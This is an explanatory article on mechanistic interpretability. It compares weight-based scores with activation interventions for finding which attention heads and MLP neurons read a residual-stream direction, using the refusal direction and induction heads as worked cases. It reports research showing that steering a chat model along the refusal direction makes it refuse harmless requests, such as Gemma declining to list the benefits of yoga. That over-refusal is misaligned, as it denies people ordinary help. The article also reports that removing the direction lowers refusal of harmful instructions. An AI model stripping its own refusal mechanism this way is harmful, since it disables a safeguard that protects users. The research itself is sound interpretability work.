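# Finding which attention heads and MLPs read a residual direction: weight scores and activation interventions compared

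## What it means to read a direction in a transformer

A transformer is the type of neural network behind today's large language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a long list of numbers, and updates those lists through a stack of layers. The last layer produces a score, or logit, for every possible next token. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what a trained network computes between the input text and these scores. Much of that work concerns directions, which are patterns in the lists of numbers that correspond to something recognisable, such as the language of a text or an upcoming refusal.

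Researchers can find such directions fairly easily, but it is harder to tell which parts of the network respond to one. They can use the weights, the numbers that stay fixed after training, to work out which parts could pick the direction up. They can also run the network on real inputs, change the activations (the numbers computed during a run) and measure the effects. The two methods can give different results, partly because they measure different things.

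### The residual stream

Both methods rest on a picture of the transformer that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out at the AI company Anthropic. At each token position a single vector, the residual stream, runs through the whole network. Each layer contains several attention heads, which move information from one position to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Every one of these components takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in. The stream itself does no processing. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, writes the vector at position i as an exact sum:

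x_i = token embedding + position embedding + Σ_c Δ_c(i)

Here Δ_c(i) is what component c added at that position, and the sum runs over all components in earlier layers. Many newer models encode position inside the attention heads and drop the second term. The vector has 768 entries in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, and can have tens of thousands in large models. Whatever a component adds stays in the stream until a later component cancels it, so a head in layer 30 can respond to something added in layer 3.

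A direction is a fixed vector d in this space, and d̂ is d scaled to length one. The amount of the direction present in x is the projection d̂·x, the sum of the products of matching entries. Since x is a sum with one term per component, the projection is also a sum with one contribution per component.

### The refusal direction

Chat models go through extra training so that they decline harmful requests. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, asked how that behaviour appears in the residual stream. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and took a difference in means:

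r = (mean of x over harmful prompts) − (mean of x over harmless prompts)

They computed this at every layer and at each template token between the user's instruction and the model's answer. Among the candidate vectors that changed little besides refusal, they kept the one with the strongest effect on refusal in a separate validation set.

Adding r to the residual stream at the layer it came from made models refuse harmless instructions. Gemma 7B, for instance, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Removing the direction, by subtracting each activation's component along it at all layers and positions, lowered refusal rates on 100 harmful instructions. Both results held in 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters. The idea that refusal depends on a single direction comes from these experiments, and later studies mostly start from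 the same method.

Arditi and colleagues wrote that the "refusal direction" might represent "harm" or "danger", or something with no simple description. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared refusals of unsafe requests with refusals of questions that a model cannot answer, using a difference in means for each kind. In six models, the two vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar (1 would mean the same direction). The parts specific to each kind appeared mainly in the last layers. So a component that responds to the refusal direction may be responding to something broader than harmfulness.

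The 2024 result also doesn't identify which heads and MLPs respond to the direction, and this gap matters more here. Both interventions act on the stream as a whole, so they show only that something downstream responds.

### How a component takes its input

No head or MLP in these models receives the raw stream. A normalisation step comes first, and in most recent models it is RMSNorm:

n = γ ⊙ x / RMS(x)

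RMS(x) is the root mean square of the entries of x, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and γ is a learned weight vector with one gain per dimension. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, worked out how this normalization changes a vector s added to the stream. The component receives γ ⊙ s divided by the RMS of the whole altered stream, which depends on the input.

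The gain can turn a direction as well as stretch it. Suppose the stream had two dimensions, with d = (0.6, 0.8) and γ = (2, 0.5). The gain changes d to (1.2, 0.4). A component with the weight vector (0.8, −0.6) has a dot product of 0.72 with this new vector, even though its dot product with d itself is zero. Elhage and colleagues point out that one can fold the gain into the weights that follow it, up to the varying scale factor. Skipping this step means comparing the weights with the wrong vector.

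An attention head has four weight matrices. For position i, and leaving out a constant scale factor inside the softmax, its output is

h_i = W_O W_V Σ_j A_ij n_j, where A_ij = softmax over j of (W_Q n_i)·(W_K n_j)

The query matrix W_Q acts on the position that receives information, and the key matrix W_K acts on the positions that might supply it. The softmax turns the query-key match scores into attention weights A_ij that sum to one. W_Q and W_K form the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends. The value and output matrices, W_V and W_O, form the OV circuit, which determines what the head copies from those positions.

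A direction can therefore enter a head through its queries, keys or values, and these three routes behave differently. Elhage and colleagues suggest a thought experiment in which we run the model once, record the attention weights, and run it again with those weights frozen. The OV circuit is then a linear map. Adding a given amount of the direction at position j changes the head's output at position i by a vector. For a given direction, the value and output matrices fix that vector's orientation, while A_ij and the normalisation factor scale it. If A_ij is zero, the output doesn't change, however well the value matrix lines up with the direction.

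The query and key routes are less straightforward because a query has an effect only in combination with keys. If adding more of the refusal direction to the query raises every position's score by the same amount, the softmax returns the same attention weights, and the head's output does not change through that route.

MLPs in models such as Llama, OLMo and Gemma consist of gated neurons. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, describe one such neuron with three weight vectors. Its contribution to the stream is

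Swish(w_gate·n) × (w_in·n) × w_out

Swish is a smooth function that is near zero for strongly negative inputs, slightly below zero for weakly negative ones, and close to its input for large positive ones. Gemma uses a similar function. The neuron reads with two weight vectors, w_gate and w_in (also known as the gate and up projections), and writes along the direction w_out.

The neuron's response depends on both readings because the two multiply. When w_in·n = 3, the neuron adds about 11.8 times w_out if the gate reading is 4, and about −0.04 times w_out if the gate reading is −6. When the gate is open and w_in·n is negative, the neuron subtracts a multiple of w_out. Gerstner and Schütze examined 12 models and found many neurons whose two reading vectors are nearly orthogonal, so a direction that lines up closely with one of them will have little overlap with the other.

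### Three questions inside the word "read"

If a head's value matrix, after the gain, lines up strongly with the refusal direction, we know from the weights that the head could respond to that direction, but not whether it does. Wang scored every possible writer–reader connection in seven models this way, and says explicitly that such a map "charts the channels the weights permit", not how they are used on actual inputs.

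Whether the head actually responds to the direction on a given set of prompts depends on the activations. It may attend to other positions on every prompt that contains the direction, just as a neuron's gate may stay closed. Testing this requires running the model, ideally while varying the amount of the direction and holding the rest of the input fixed. If a head's output differs between harmful and harmless prompts, the head could still be reacting to some difference other than the direction.

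There is also the causal question of whether the response changes the model's output. A head can respond strongly, but later components may cancel its contribution, or several other heads may supply the same one. Later components sometimes compensate for the removal of an earlier one, which researchers call self-repair. Switching off a single component can therefore make it look unimportant even when it does read the direction.

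Results on refusal show why the last two questions need separate answers. In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to tell harmful from harmless prompts using the outputs of attention layers and MLPs. Attention outputs separated the prompts better on average in all 36 model versions they tested. Yet in all 18 instruction-tuned versions, MLPs did more than attention to make the model favour refusal words on harmful prompts relative to harmless ones. In those versions, a search for components that carry information about harm would have favoured attention, while a search for components that push toward refusal would have favoured MLPs.

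### Direct and total effects

Causal claims also need to distinguish a direction's direct effect on a component from its total effect. Suppose the refusal direction is in the residual stream after layer 10, and an MLP in layer 20 reads from that stream. The direction reaches the MLP directly through the stream. It also affects the MLP indirectly, because heads and MLPs in the layers between respond to the direction and add their own outputs to the stream. The direct effect covers only the first route, while the total effect covers both. Comparing the MLP's weights with the direction is evidence only about the direct effect. A component can score near zero on that comparison and still be essential, because it can read what earlier components write in response to the direction.

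The same distinction applies to effects on the model's answer. Weng and colleagues paired 100 harmful prompts with 100 benign ones. In Gemma4-12B, they took attention outputs from the harmful runs at a preselected set of layers and inserted them into the matching benign runs, at the position just before the answer. Refusals of the benign requests rose from 14 to 58, a total effect of 44. When they repeated the insertion while resetting a set of downstream MLPs to their outputs from the untouched benign run, refusals rose only to 16. Nearly all of the effect had therefore passed through those MLPs.

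It is less clear how far this generalises. A finer measure compares the scores of refusal words with those of compliance words. On this measure, the share of the effect that the reset blocked ranged from 11% in Qwen3.5-9B to 87% in Gemma4-12B, among tests that had no reasoning phase and where the insertion had a clear effect. In Gemma, resetting a random set of later MLPs blocked 74% of the effect that harmful attention outputs had on benign prompts, compared with 82% for the selected set. These results are decent evidence that late MLPs as a group pass the signal on in some models, but much weaker evidence about which MLPs do so.

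### Readers and writers

Much published work on refusal has found the components that write a direction, though it can look as if it has found the ones that read it. The usual method projects each component's output onto the direction. Arditi and colleagues ranked attention heads this way in Qwen 1.8B and studied the top eight, which write the refusal direction into the residual stream. Son and colleagues also chose heads by their contribution to a direction, in their case the late part specific to questions a model cannot answer.

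Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, used interventions to test which components write the refusal direction. In four models, they removed the direction from the outputs of individual attention layers and MLPs. Removing it from the outputs of 28–48% of the components upstream of a chosen layer reproduced 88–101% of the effect of removing it from the residual stream at that layer. This is good causal evidence about how the model assembles the direction, but every component tested comes before the chosen layer, so the experiment cannot identify which components respond to the direction afterwards.

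A component can both read and write a direction. Gerstner and Schütze describe "enrichment" neurons, which read a direction and add more of nearly the same one. They also describe neurons whose output vector is nearly orthogonal to both reading vectors. If a neuron of this second kind responded to the refusal direction by raising the score for the word "sorry", it would be a reader worth finding, yet projecting its output onto the refusal direction could give almost zero. A component that writes the direction may not read it at all, and may instead be responding to the words of the request.

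So the search for readers has to work from the input side, through either weights or interventions, which require very different amounts of computation. Wang's program scored all 630 million candidate connections in GPT-2 small in 15 seconds on one consumer graphics card. Weng and colleagues generated 4,200 complete answers to test one proposed pathway in seven model configurations. If weight scores reliably found the right components, there would be little reason to run interventions. When does a high weight score identify a component whose response to the direction changes the output, and when can only an intervention find such a component?

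## Two heads and two neurons: computing both kinds of score by hand

Computing a weight score for a direction r takes a few matrix products, and the simplest intervention takes one extra run of the model. With two made-up heads and two made-up neurons, we can compute both kinds of score by hand and see why they sometimes disagree.

### Scoring one direction from the weights

We first fold the normalisation gain into the reading weights by multiplying each weight by the gain for its dimension. GPT-2's older kind of normalisation also subtracts the mean of the entries, and Wang folds that subtraction into the weights too. Applying the gain to r instead would give the same dot products but different vector lengths, so the cosines would change slightly. From here on, W_Q, W_K, W_V, w_gate and w_in include the gain.

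The division by the RMS can't be folded in. All the heads in a layer share the same divisor at a given token, so it doesn't affect their ranking there. The divisor can differ between layers or tokens, and a weight score doesn't account for that.

An attention head has a separate score for each of its three inputs:

value side: ‖W_O W_V r‖

key side: ‖W_Qᵀ W_K r‖

query side: ‖W_Kᵀ W_Q r‖

The value-side score is the length of the vector that the head would write if it gave all its attention to a token containing r. The OV gain is this score divided by the length of r, so a head with an OV gain of 3 turns one unit of the direction into an output of length 3. When r is a steering vector, Cheng and colleagues call W_O W_V r the steering value vector. In models that normalise again after attention, they also multiply it by the gain of that second normalisation.

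The value score should use the product of W_V and W_O, even though W_V is the matrix that reads the stream. Doubling W_V and halving W_O doubles ‖W_V r‖ but changes neither the product nor the head's behaviour. The same argument applies to the keys, where Wang gives a further reason to use the product of the query and key matrices. A key matrix can respond strongly to a direction that the query matrix never matches. That direction has no influence on attention, but ‖W_K r‖ would still be large.

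For a gated neuron the scores are two cosines, cos(r, w_gate) and cos(r, w_in), where w_in holds the up weights. Gerstner and Schütze point out that flipping the signs of both w_in and w_out doesn't change the neuron's behavior, so the sign of the up cosine matters only in combination with the sign of w_out. They also find that many neurons with nearly orthogonal gate and up vectors seem to use both for the same concept, which they call "double checking". A neuron that tests for refusal in two different ways might therefore have only moderate cosines with a single refusal direction.

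### How high is a high score?

Raw sizes are hard to compare between readers, because some components have large weights in every direction. Wang's normalised form divides that out:

C² = ‖Xᵀr‖² / (‖X‖² ‖r‖²)

Here Xᵀ is the matrix that multiplies the stream, such as W_O W_V for the value side, and ‖X‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For a neuron, X is a single weight vector and C is the absolute cosine. One can think of C² as the share of a reader's total sensitivity that falls on r. In a stream with d dimensions, the shares for any d mutually perpendicular directions add up to 1, so the average share for a random direction is exactly 1/d, whatever the reader's weights are. In GPT-2 small, where d = 768, that is about 0.0013.

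Individual scores vary around this average. In 768 dimensions, the cosine between a fixed vector and a random one has a standard deviation of 0.036. Wang calculates that its absolute value exceeds 0.15 about 3 times in 100,000. GPT-2 small has 36,864 neurons, so an unrelated direction should pass 0.15 with about one of them by chance. A search that reports only its best match therefore needs a higher threshold than a test of one neuron picked in advance.

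The cosine expected by chance is smaller in larger models. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) compares refusal directions with the output vectors of neurons in a model with a 5,120-dimensional residual stream. The mean absolute cosine over all neurons was 0.012, close to the chance level of about 0.011. But strong alignment was 4.1 to 6.5 times as common among neurons linked to the model's remarks about being evaluated as among random neurons from the same layers. The output vectors are writing weights, but the same chance level applies to reading weights.

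Random directions are also a fairly easy baseline to beat, because the trained weights in a layer can share structure that random vectors lack. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) instead compares each component with others from its own layer. For an MLP neuron, the paper takes the larger of the absolute gate and up cosines, then measures how far it is above the scores of 2,000 randomly drawn neurons in that layer. This score has no sign, and it doesn't measure influence that travels through attention patterns.

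Raw gain and normalised alignment can rank the same readers in opposite orders. Suppose head 1 has an OV gain of 3 for r and a total weight norm ‖X‖ of 30, while head 2 has a gain of 0.5 and a norm of 2. Then C² is 9/900 = 0.01 for head 1 and 0.25/4 = 0.0625 for head 2. Head 1 would pass on six times as much of the direction for the same attention, but r takes up a larger share of what head 2 can read. Raw gain is more useful for estimating how much a head could add to the stream, and alignment for judging whether it specialises in r.

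Alignment behaves oddly as a measure of influence. A reader that copied every direction equally well would pass r on in full and still score exactly 1/d, the chance level. The maximum score also depends on the kind of component. A neuron's C² can reach 1, but a head that spreads its sensitivity evenly over 64 directions can't score above 1/64 for any one of them.

### Attention scores need a vector on each side

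The value-side score at least describes something the head would do with r by itself. The query and key scores don't, because an attention score is a product of two inputs. Write the input at the query position as a + r and the input at the key position as b + r, where a and b are everything else. With M = W_Qᵀ W_K, the score is

aᵀMb + aᵀMr + rᵀMb + rᵀMr

before the usual constant scaling. The term aᵀMr is the effect of r on the key side, and its size depends on a. The query-side term rᵀMb depends on b in the same way. Only rᵀMr follows from r and the weights alone, and it appears only when both positions contain the direction.

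When a head attends to two tokens with equal attention scores, each gets an attention weight of 0.5. Adding r to one token changes that token's score by aᵀMr, where a is the query's input. If aᵀMr is 2, attention to that token rises to 0.88. If it is −2, attention falls to 0.12, and if a is perpendicular to Mr, attention doesn't change. The key-side score ‖Mr‖ is the same in all three cases. It limits how much r can change the attention score for a query input of a given norm, but it doesn't determine whether attention rises, falls or stays the same.

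The missing vector can come from the activations of a real run. An update in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's series of interpretability articles, describes a method that expands the query and key activations into features (directions with a recognisable meaning) and works with their products. The vector can also come from the weights, for instance as the output of a known earlier head.

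Distance adds a further complication in models with rotary position encoding, including the Pythia and Mistral families. These models rotate pairs of entries in each query and key by an angle proportional to the token's position. Two rotations combine into one that depends only on how far apart the tokens are, so the matrix between the two inputs becomes

M(Δ) = W_Qᵀ R(Δ) W_K

where Δ is the distance and R(Δ) is the combined rotation. There is no longer a single QK matrix to score r against.

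The effect can be large even over a few tokens. The fastest pair of entries turns by one radian per token. If the query and key both equal (1, 0) in that pair before rotation, their dot product is 1 at distance zero, 0.54 at one token, −0.42 at two and −0.99 at three. The same direction can raise the attention score at one distance and lower it at another. The slowest pairs barely turn over so few tokens, and some models leave part of each query and key unrotated, as *Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models* (2025) describes.

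How much this matters varies from head to head. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (Bento, 2026) splits M(Δ) into the plain product W_Qᵀ W_K and a remainder that changes with distance. It then measures the squared size of the remainder relative to that of the plain product, averaged over distances of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. In four models of up to 7 billion parameters, the ten heads best at copying from repeated sequences all had low values, within the bottom 7% to 30% of heads. For heads like these, a score that ignores distance is probably a fair summary. But the measure covers the whole matrix, and the rotation could still strongly affect a particular r, so it is safer to compute ‖M(Δ)r‖ at the distances that occur in the prompts.

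The value side is simpler because, under ordinary rotary encoding, the OV circuit is the same matrix at every distance. Distance can still change how much of r a head passes on, but only by changing the attention weights. *RoVE* (2026) notes that the OV matrix is fixed and proposes a variant that rotates the values too.

### Removing the direction from one component's input

The simplest intervention is to run the model twice on the same prompt and, in the second run, give one component x − r instead of x. The stream still carries r to every other component. If the chosen component's output changes, it reads r on this prompt. If the model's answer also changes, that reading affects behaviour. This test can show which component responds to r, unlike removing r from the whole stream, as Arditi and colleagues did.

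The refusal direction r is a difference in means, so subtracting all of r moves the average harmful activation to the harmless average at the layer and token where r was measured. Subtracting each activation's own component along r sets its projection onto r to zero. The two methods can give different answers because harmless prompts don't necessarily have a projection of zero.

The normalisation step can also produce a false positive. Suppose r accounts for a fifth of the squared length of x and is perpendicular to the rest. Subtracting r before the normalisation shrinks the RMS by about 11%, so the rest of the normalised input grows by about 12%. A component with no weight on r would then change its output. Cheng and colleagues avoid this in their tests on attention values by subtracting the normalised steering vector after the normalisation step. They do this at every head during a steered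 run, but the same subtraction works for a single head.

Subtracting r from only a head's value input leaves the queries and keys unchanged, so the attention weights stay fixed. Subtracting r from only the key input tests whether r attracts attention. Separate tests matter because a head can depend on r through one of these inputs and not the others.

The drawback is that each component needs its own run on each prompt, and a model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 heads in addition to its neurons.

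### The two heads

Now take heads 1 and 2 from above, ignore normalisation, and let r have size 2 at the instruction token and be absent everywhere else. Both heads write at the last token of the prompt. Head 1 gives the instruction token an attention weight of 0.02, and head 2 gives it 0.9. Removing r from a head's value input changes its output by

OV gain × attention to the instruction token × size of r

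which is 3 × 0.02 × 2 = 0.12 for head 1 and 0.5 × 0.9 × 2 = 0.9 for head 2. The gains favour head 1 by a factor of 6, but on this prompt head 2 passes on 7.5 times as much.

Suppose instead that r has size 2 at every token, as it would if someone added it throughout the prompt. A head's attention weights always sum to one, so it no longer matters where the head attends. Head 1 passes on 3 × 2 = 6 and head 2 passes on 0.5 × 2 = 1. The gains now give both the right order and the right ratio.

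| Head | OV gain | Attention to instruction token | Output change, r at that token only | Output change, r at every token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |

Both columns are cases of one formula. The change in a head's output is its OV gain times the sum of A_ij c_j over all tokens j, where c_j is the amount of r at token j. The gain comes from the weights and the sum from the activations. Ranking heads by gain works when the sums differ by a smaller factor than the gains do. If r were present at only one token, head 1's output would change more than head 2's once head 1's attention to that token passed 0.15.

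Normalised alignment does no better in general. It ranked head 2 higher, which happens to be right when r is at one token but is wrong when r is at every token. Neither weight score includes attention, so each score is the same in both cases.

The direction may also be part of why head 2 attends to the instruction token. Suppose r on the key side contributes 3 to that token's attention score. Subtracting r from head 2's key input alone would lower the attention weight from 0.9 to about 0.31, so the head would pass on 0.31 of the direction instead of 0.9. It would also copy more from the other tokens, because the attention weights must sum to 1. A test on the value input alone would miss this second dependence on r.

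### The two neurons

We evaluate neurons A and B at the instruction token, where r has size 2. Each neuron's activation is SiLU(gate input) × up input, where SiLU(z) = z × sigmoid(z) is the function called Swish in the background section.

Neuron A has an up weight of 1 and a gate weight of 0 on r, so r adds 2 to its up input. Other content in the stream sets its gate input to −4. SiLU(−4) is about −0.072, so removing r changes the activation by only 2 × 0.072, or about 0.14.

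Neuron B has a gate weight of 0.5 on r and no up weight on it. Other content gives it an up input of 3 and leaves its gate input at 0. With r present, the gate input is 1 and the activation is 3 × SiLU(1), or about 2.19. Without r, the gate input and the activation are both 0. This change is about 15 times neuron A's, even though neuron B's weight on r is half the size.

As with the heads, other content could reverse the result. If that content held neuron A's gate input at +4, removing r would change the activation by about 7.86, and the weight ranking would be right. Neuron B's response also depends on context, though less sharply. Removing r would change its activation by about 0.21 if the gate input started at −4 instead of 0, and by about 3.12 if it started at +4. If the up input were zero, removing r wouldn't change neuron B's activation at all.

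The weight score for a neuron leaves out the state of the other input, much as the score for a head leaves out attention. Comparing neurons with heads also requires multiplying the neuron's activation, which is a single number, by the length of w_out to get the size of what the neuron adds to the stream.

### A neuron that depends on r without reading it

Suppose neuron C is in a later layer, at the last token. Its gate and up vectors have no weight on r, but its up vector has a weight of 1 on the direction in which head 2 writes. Other content holds its gate input at 2. Subtracting r from neuron C's own input doesn't change its activation, so the direct effect is zero, matching its weight scores.

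Removing r from the stream at the instruction token gives a different answer. Head 2's output shrinks by 0.9, neuron C's up input falls by the same amount, and its activation drops by 0.9 × SiLU(2), or about 1.59. All of this total effect arrives through head 2, so subtracting r from head 2's value input alone would produce the same drop. In a real network, r could reach neuron C by many routes, which path patching isolates one at a time. The weights also contain evidence of this link, but finding it requires comparing neuron C's reading vectors with what head 2 writes, and that comparison scores a pair of components rather than r.

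Neuron C can also mask head 2's importance. Suppose each unit of head 2's output raises the logit for a refusal word by 0.5, and each unit of neuron C's activation lowers it by 0.25. Subtracting r from head 2's value input then lowers the logit by 0.45 directly, but it also reduces neuron C's activation, which raises the logit by about 0.40. The net drop is only about 0.05. An experiment that recorded only the model's final answer could easily miss head 2, even though it responds more strongly to r than the other head does.

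## Induction heads: finding connected heads from weights alone

A weight score can compare what one head writes with what a later head reads, without anyone choosing a direction in advance. Researchers have tested such scores mainly on induction heads, because activation experiments had already shown what these heads read and which earlier heads write it.

### What an induction head reads

An induction head continues text that has appeared before. Suppose a passage contains "Harry Potter" and later reaches "Harry" again. At the second "Harry", the head attends to the earlier "Potter" and copies it, which raises the score of "Potter" as the next token.

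When "Harry" appears a second time, the induction head has to find the token that followed the first "Harry", but the embedding of "Potter" contains no record of what came before it. At "Potter", a previous-token head in an earlier layer attends one token back and writes information about "Harry" into the residual stream. The induction head's key at "Potter" then matches its query at the second "Harry". *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) starts from the hypothesis that the keys depend only on the previous-token head, while the queries and values depend only on the token at their own position.

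In a replication note in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research tested part of this account in two-layer models without MLPs. Removing the previous-token head made the models' predictions worse. Keeping the head but forcing it to attend exactly one token back recovered 99% of the lost performance. A simple rule for the induction head, attending to exact matches and otherwise to the first token, recovered only about 65%, so real induction heads do more than this rule describes.

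### The composition score

Elhage and colleagues introduced a score for how strongly one head reads another's output. It replaces the single direction r with the writer's whole output matrix, W = W_O W_V:

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

R is the matrix through which the later head reads. As in the single-direction scores, it is W_Kᵀ W_Q for queries, W_Qᵀ W_K for keys and W_O W_V for values. If W is a single column r, C is the normalised score from the worked example.

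For two heads, Wang shows that C² is a weighted average:

C² = Σ_k Σ_l p_k q_l cos²θ_kl

Here p_k is the share of the reader's squared weight on its k-th input direction, q_l is the share of the writer's on its l-th output direction, and θ_kl is the angle between the two directions. Suppose a reader has 90% of its squared weight on direction u and 10% on v, while a writer has half on u and half on a direction orthogonal to both u and v. Then C² is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. If the writer used v instead of u, C² would be 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05.

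### An early comparison in a small model

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, compared composition scores with interventions in a two-layer, attention-only model with eight heads per layer. Each input contained two images with their labels, followed by an image matching one of the two, and the model had to give the matching image's label.

Attention patterns suggested that heads 1, 2 and 5 in the first layer were previous-token heads. When the researchers deleted all three but held the second layer's attention patterns at their normal values, accuracy stayed at 99.85%. When they held the value vectors instead and let attention change, accuracy fell to 69.87%. Deleting the other five heads gave 34.27% with attention held and 99.32% with values held. So the three heads mainly affected where later heads attended, and the other five mainly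 affected what those later heads copied.

Individual connections were harder to trace. Deleting one first-layer head at a time made only head 2 look important, because the others could partly replace one another. Singh and colleagues then kept only one head active in each layer, with the second layer's values held fixed. They found six working connections from the three previous-token heads to three induction heads. The best one gave about 90% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing between the two labels in the input.

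The composition scores showed the main connections, including those from head 2 to two of the induction heads, but the researchers found the scores "way noisier" than their experiments. They compared the two by eye and reported no measure of agreement. Their version of the score multiplied the writer's W_O by the reader's key or value matrix alone, so it could count key directions that no query matches. The residual stream had only 64 dimensions, which makes chance overlaps larger than in GPT-2. The noise may therefore be partly specific to this model and formula.

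### Why random orientation is the wrong comparison

Wang used the full matrices and calculated what C² would be by chance. The calculation rotates one head's matrix at random relative to the other's and leaves the shares p and q unchanged. The mean is exactly 1/d, as for a single direction, and the variance is

Var(C²) = 2 / ((d − 1)(d + 2)) × (Σ p_k² − 1/d) × (Σ q_l² − 1/d)

When a head spreads its weight over many directions, the sums are small and chance changes the score very little. If two GPT-2 small heads each spread their weight evenly over 64 directions, the score's standard deviation is about 2% of its mean, so a pair scoring 4% above the mean is about two standard deviations above it. Real heads spread their weight less evenly, so their scores vary somewhat more.

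The chance distribution is so narrow that most head pairs look significant. In each of Wang's seven models, 70–89% of head pairs were more than two standard deviations from chance, averaged over the query, key and value sides. On the key side in GPT-2 small, 55% were that far above chance and 34% were that far below.

The formula holds in randomly initialised models, where only 2–3% of pairs fell outside the range expected by chance on either side. In two Pythia models, 61–84% of query-side and key-side pairs were already significantly above chance after 1,000 training steps.

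In GPT-2 small, 47% of all candidates would pass the test, so it is useless for selecting connections. Trained heads probably tend to use some of the same parts of the residual stream, so two heads can overlap much more than random heads do even if neither depends on the other.

### Selecting 1,051 edges

Wang therefore compared trained pairs with other trained pairs. An edge is one writer, one reader and one of the reader's three inputs. Each edge competes only with edges that have the same type of input and the same distance in layers:

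z = (C − median) / (1.4826 × MAD)

MAD is the median absolute distance from the group's median, and the constant makes it comparable to a standard deviation. A few extreme scores barely affect the median or the MAD. When Wang used the mean and standard deviation instead, the strongest connections inflated the estimated spread so much that 61% of the selected edges disappeared.

Wang then converted each z into a p-value and applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sets a cut-off so that at most 5% of the selected edges should be false discoveries. In GPT-2 small, 1,051 of 28,512 candidate edges passed.

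For "false" edges, the procedure estimates how many selected edges would have scored that high if they were typical of their group, not how many the model doesn't use.

L4H11 (head 11 in layer 4) is a previous-token head according to other evidence, and it ranked first among the 60 to 84 possible key-side writers into each of GPT-2 small's five induction heads.

*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) had already identified the same head, L4H11, using path patching. On sentences that mention a name twice, the researchers changed only what each earlier head contributed to the induction heads' keys. L4H11 and L2H2 had the main effects on the answer. The same test on the queries found no significant effect, although other researchers had described a form of induction in GPT-2 that works through queries. Weights and interventions therefore both identify L4H11 as a head that feeds the induction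 heads' keys.

### A different score gives a different list

Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, argue that the composition score can overemphasise a few dominant directions. Their alternative, the projection kernel, depends only on which directions a matrix can read or write, not on how strongly it does so. It sums cos²θ over the principal angles between the two subspaces, so for GPT-2 small it ranges from 0 for orthogonal subspaces to 64 for identical ones. In the example with u and v, C² was 0.45 in one case and 0.05 in the other, but the projection kernel would be 1 in both because the heads share one direction either way.

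Across all head pairs in GPT-2 small, the two scores had rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.89. Among pairs in the top 3% on at least one score, the correlations fell to between −0.25 and 0.19. Selecting pairs this way lowers the correlation by itself, but a search for connections would return these same pairs.

Yamagiwa and colleagues compared the rankings by how highly each placed 36 heads, out of 144, with known roles in one language task. The average area under the precision–recall curve was 0.395 for the projection kernel and 0.265 for the composition score. A random ranking would get about 0.25, since a quarter of the heads count as correct. Both scored higher on the key side, where the kernel reached 0.451 and the composition score 0.352.

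A clear weakness of this test is that it rewards any pair of labelled heads, even if the two are not connected. A pair of unlabelled heads may also matter for some other task. The kernel's top 30 omitted some links that earlier experiments had established.

The strongest key-side hub was L4H7, whose output overlaps with the keys of many later heads. When the researchers ran the model, L4H7 attended mostly to its own position. It may therefore pass on information that later heads could read from the residual stream anyway, and the researchers leave open how much it adds.

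### Freezing a whole community

Wang's own test of the edges used groups of heads. A standard clustering algorithm divided GPT-2 small's connected heads into five communities, and one community of 30 heads contained all five induction heads. This held in all ten runs.

Each test prompt consisted of 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. The model can predict only the copy, which it does by induction. The induction gain is the drop in average prediction loss from the first block to the copy. Wang froze heads by replacing the information they gathered through attention with its average over the test data. A frozen head writes a constant vector regardless of the prompt. Each frozen set had its own random control sets, matched to it in the number of heads per layer.

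| Heads frozen in GPT-2 small | Number | Induction gain lost | Median for random controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole community | 30 | 94.7% | 1.9% |
| The five induction heads | 5 | 60.8% | 0.5% |
| Community without those five | 25 | 72.9% | 2.8% |
| L4H11 | 1 | 1.9% | 0.1% |
| Community without those five and L4H11 | 24 | 13.5% | 5.6% |

Surprisingly, freezing L4H11 alone had almost no effect, even though it ranked first as a writer into every induction head. Freezing the other 24 heads caused a drop of 13.5%, which is within the range of their random controls (one control set caused a drop of 36.1%). Freezing all 25 together caused a drop of 72.9%. Some of the 24 can probably supply what L4H11 normally supplies. Removing only one head at a time would have missed a connection that showed up in both the weights and path patching.

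The result for the 25 heads is also the best evidence that the community boundary is meaningful, because it excludes the heads already associated with induction and none of its random controls caused a drop of more than 3.5%.

GPT-2 medium gave a similar result, where freezing the community removed 93.4% of the gain, compared with 2.0% for controls. Freezing only the model's five strongest induction heads removed just 4.7%. The evidence is weaker for Pythia-2.8B and GPT-Neo-125M. In Pythia-2.8B, the community contained 443 of 1,024 heads, so finding induction inside it narrows the search much less. Freezing layer-matched controls in that model removed 90.5% of the gain, but half of the control heads had to come from the community. In GPT-Neo-125M, freezing layer-matched controls removed 97.1% of the gain, so the test is uninformative.

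Even in GPT-2 small, this is a limited test of the map. Wang picked the community because it held the induction heads, which were already known from their attention patterns on repeated text. Nobody ran a comparable test on the other four communities, or used the map to predict the function of an unfamiliar community and then tested the prediction. The experiment is good evidence that the community contains what GPT-2 small needs for induction. But freezing a head blocks its output to every later component, so the experiment doesn't show that any one of the selected edges carries the signal.

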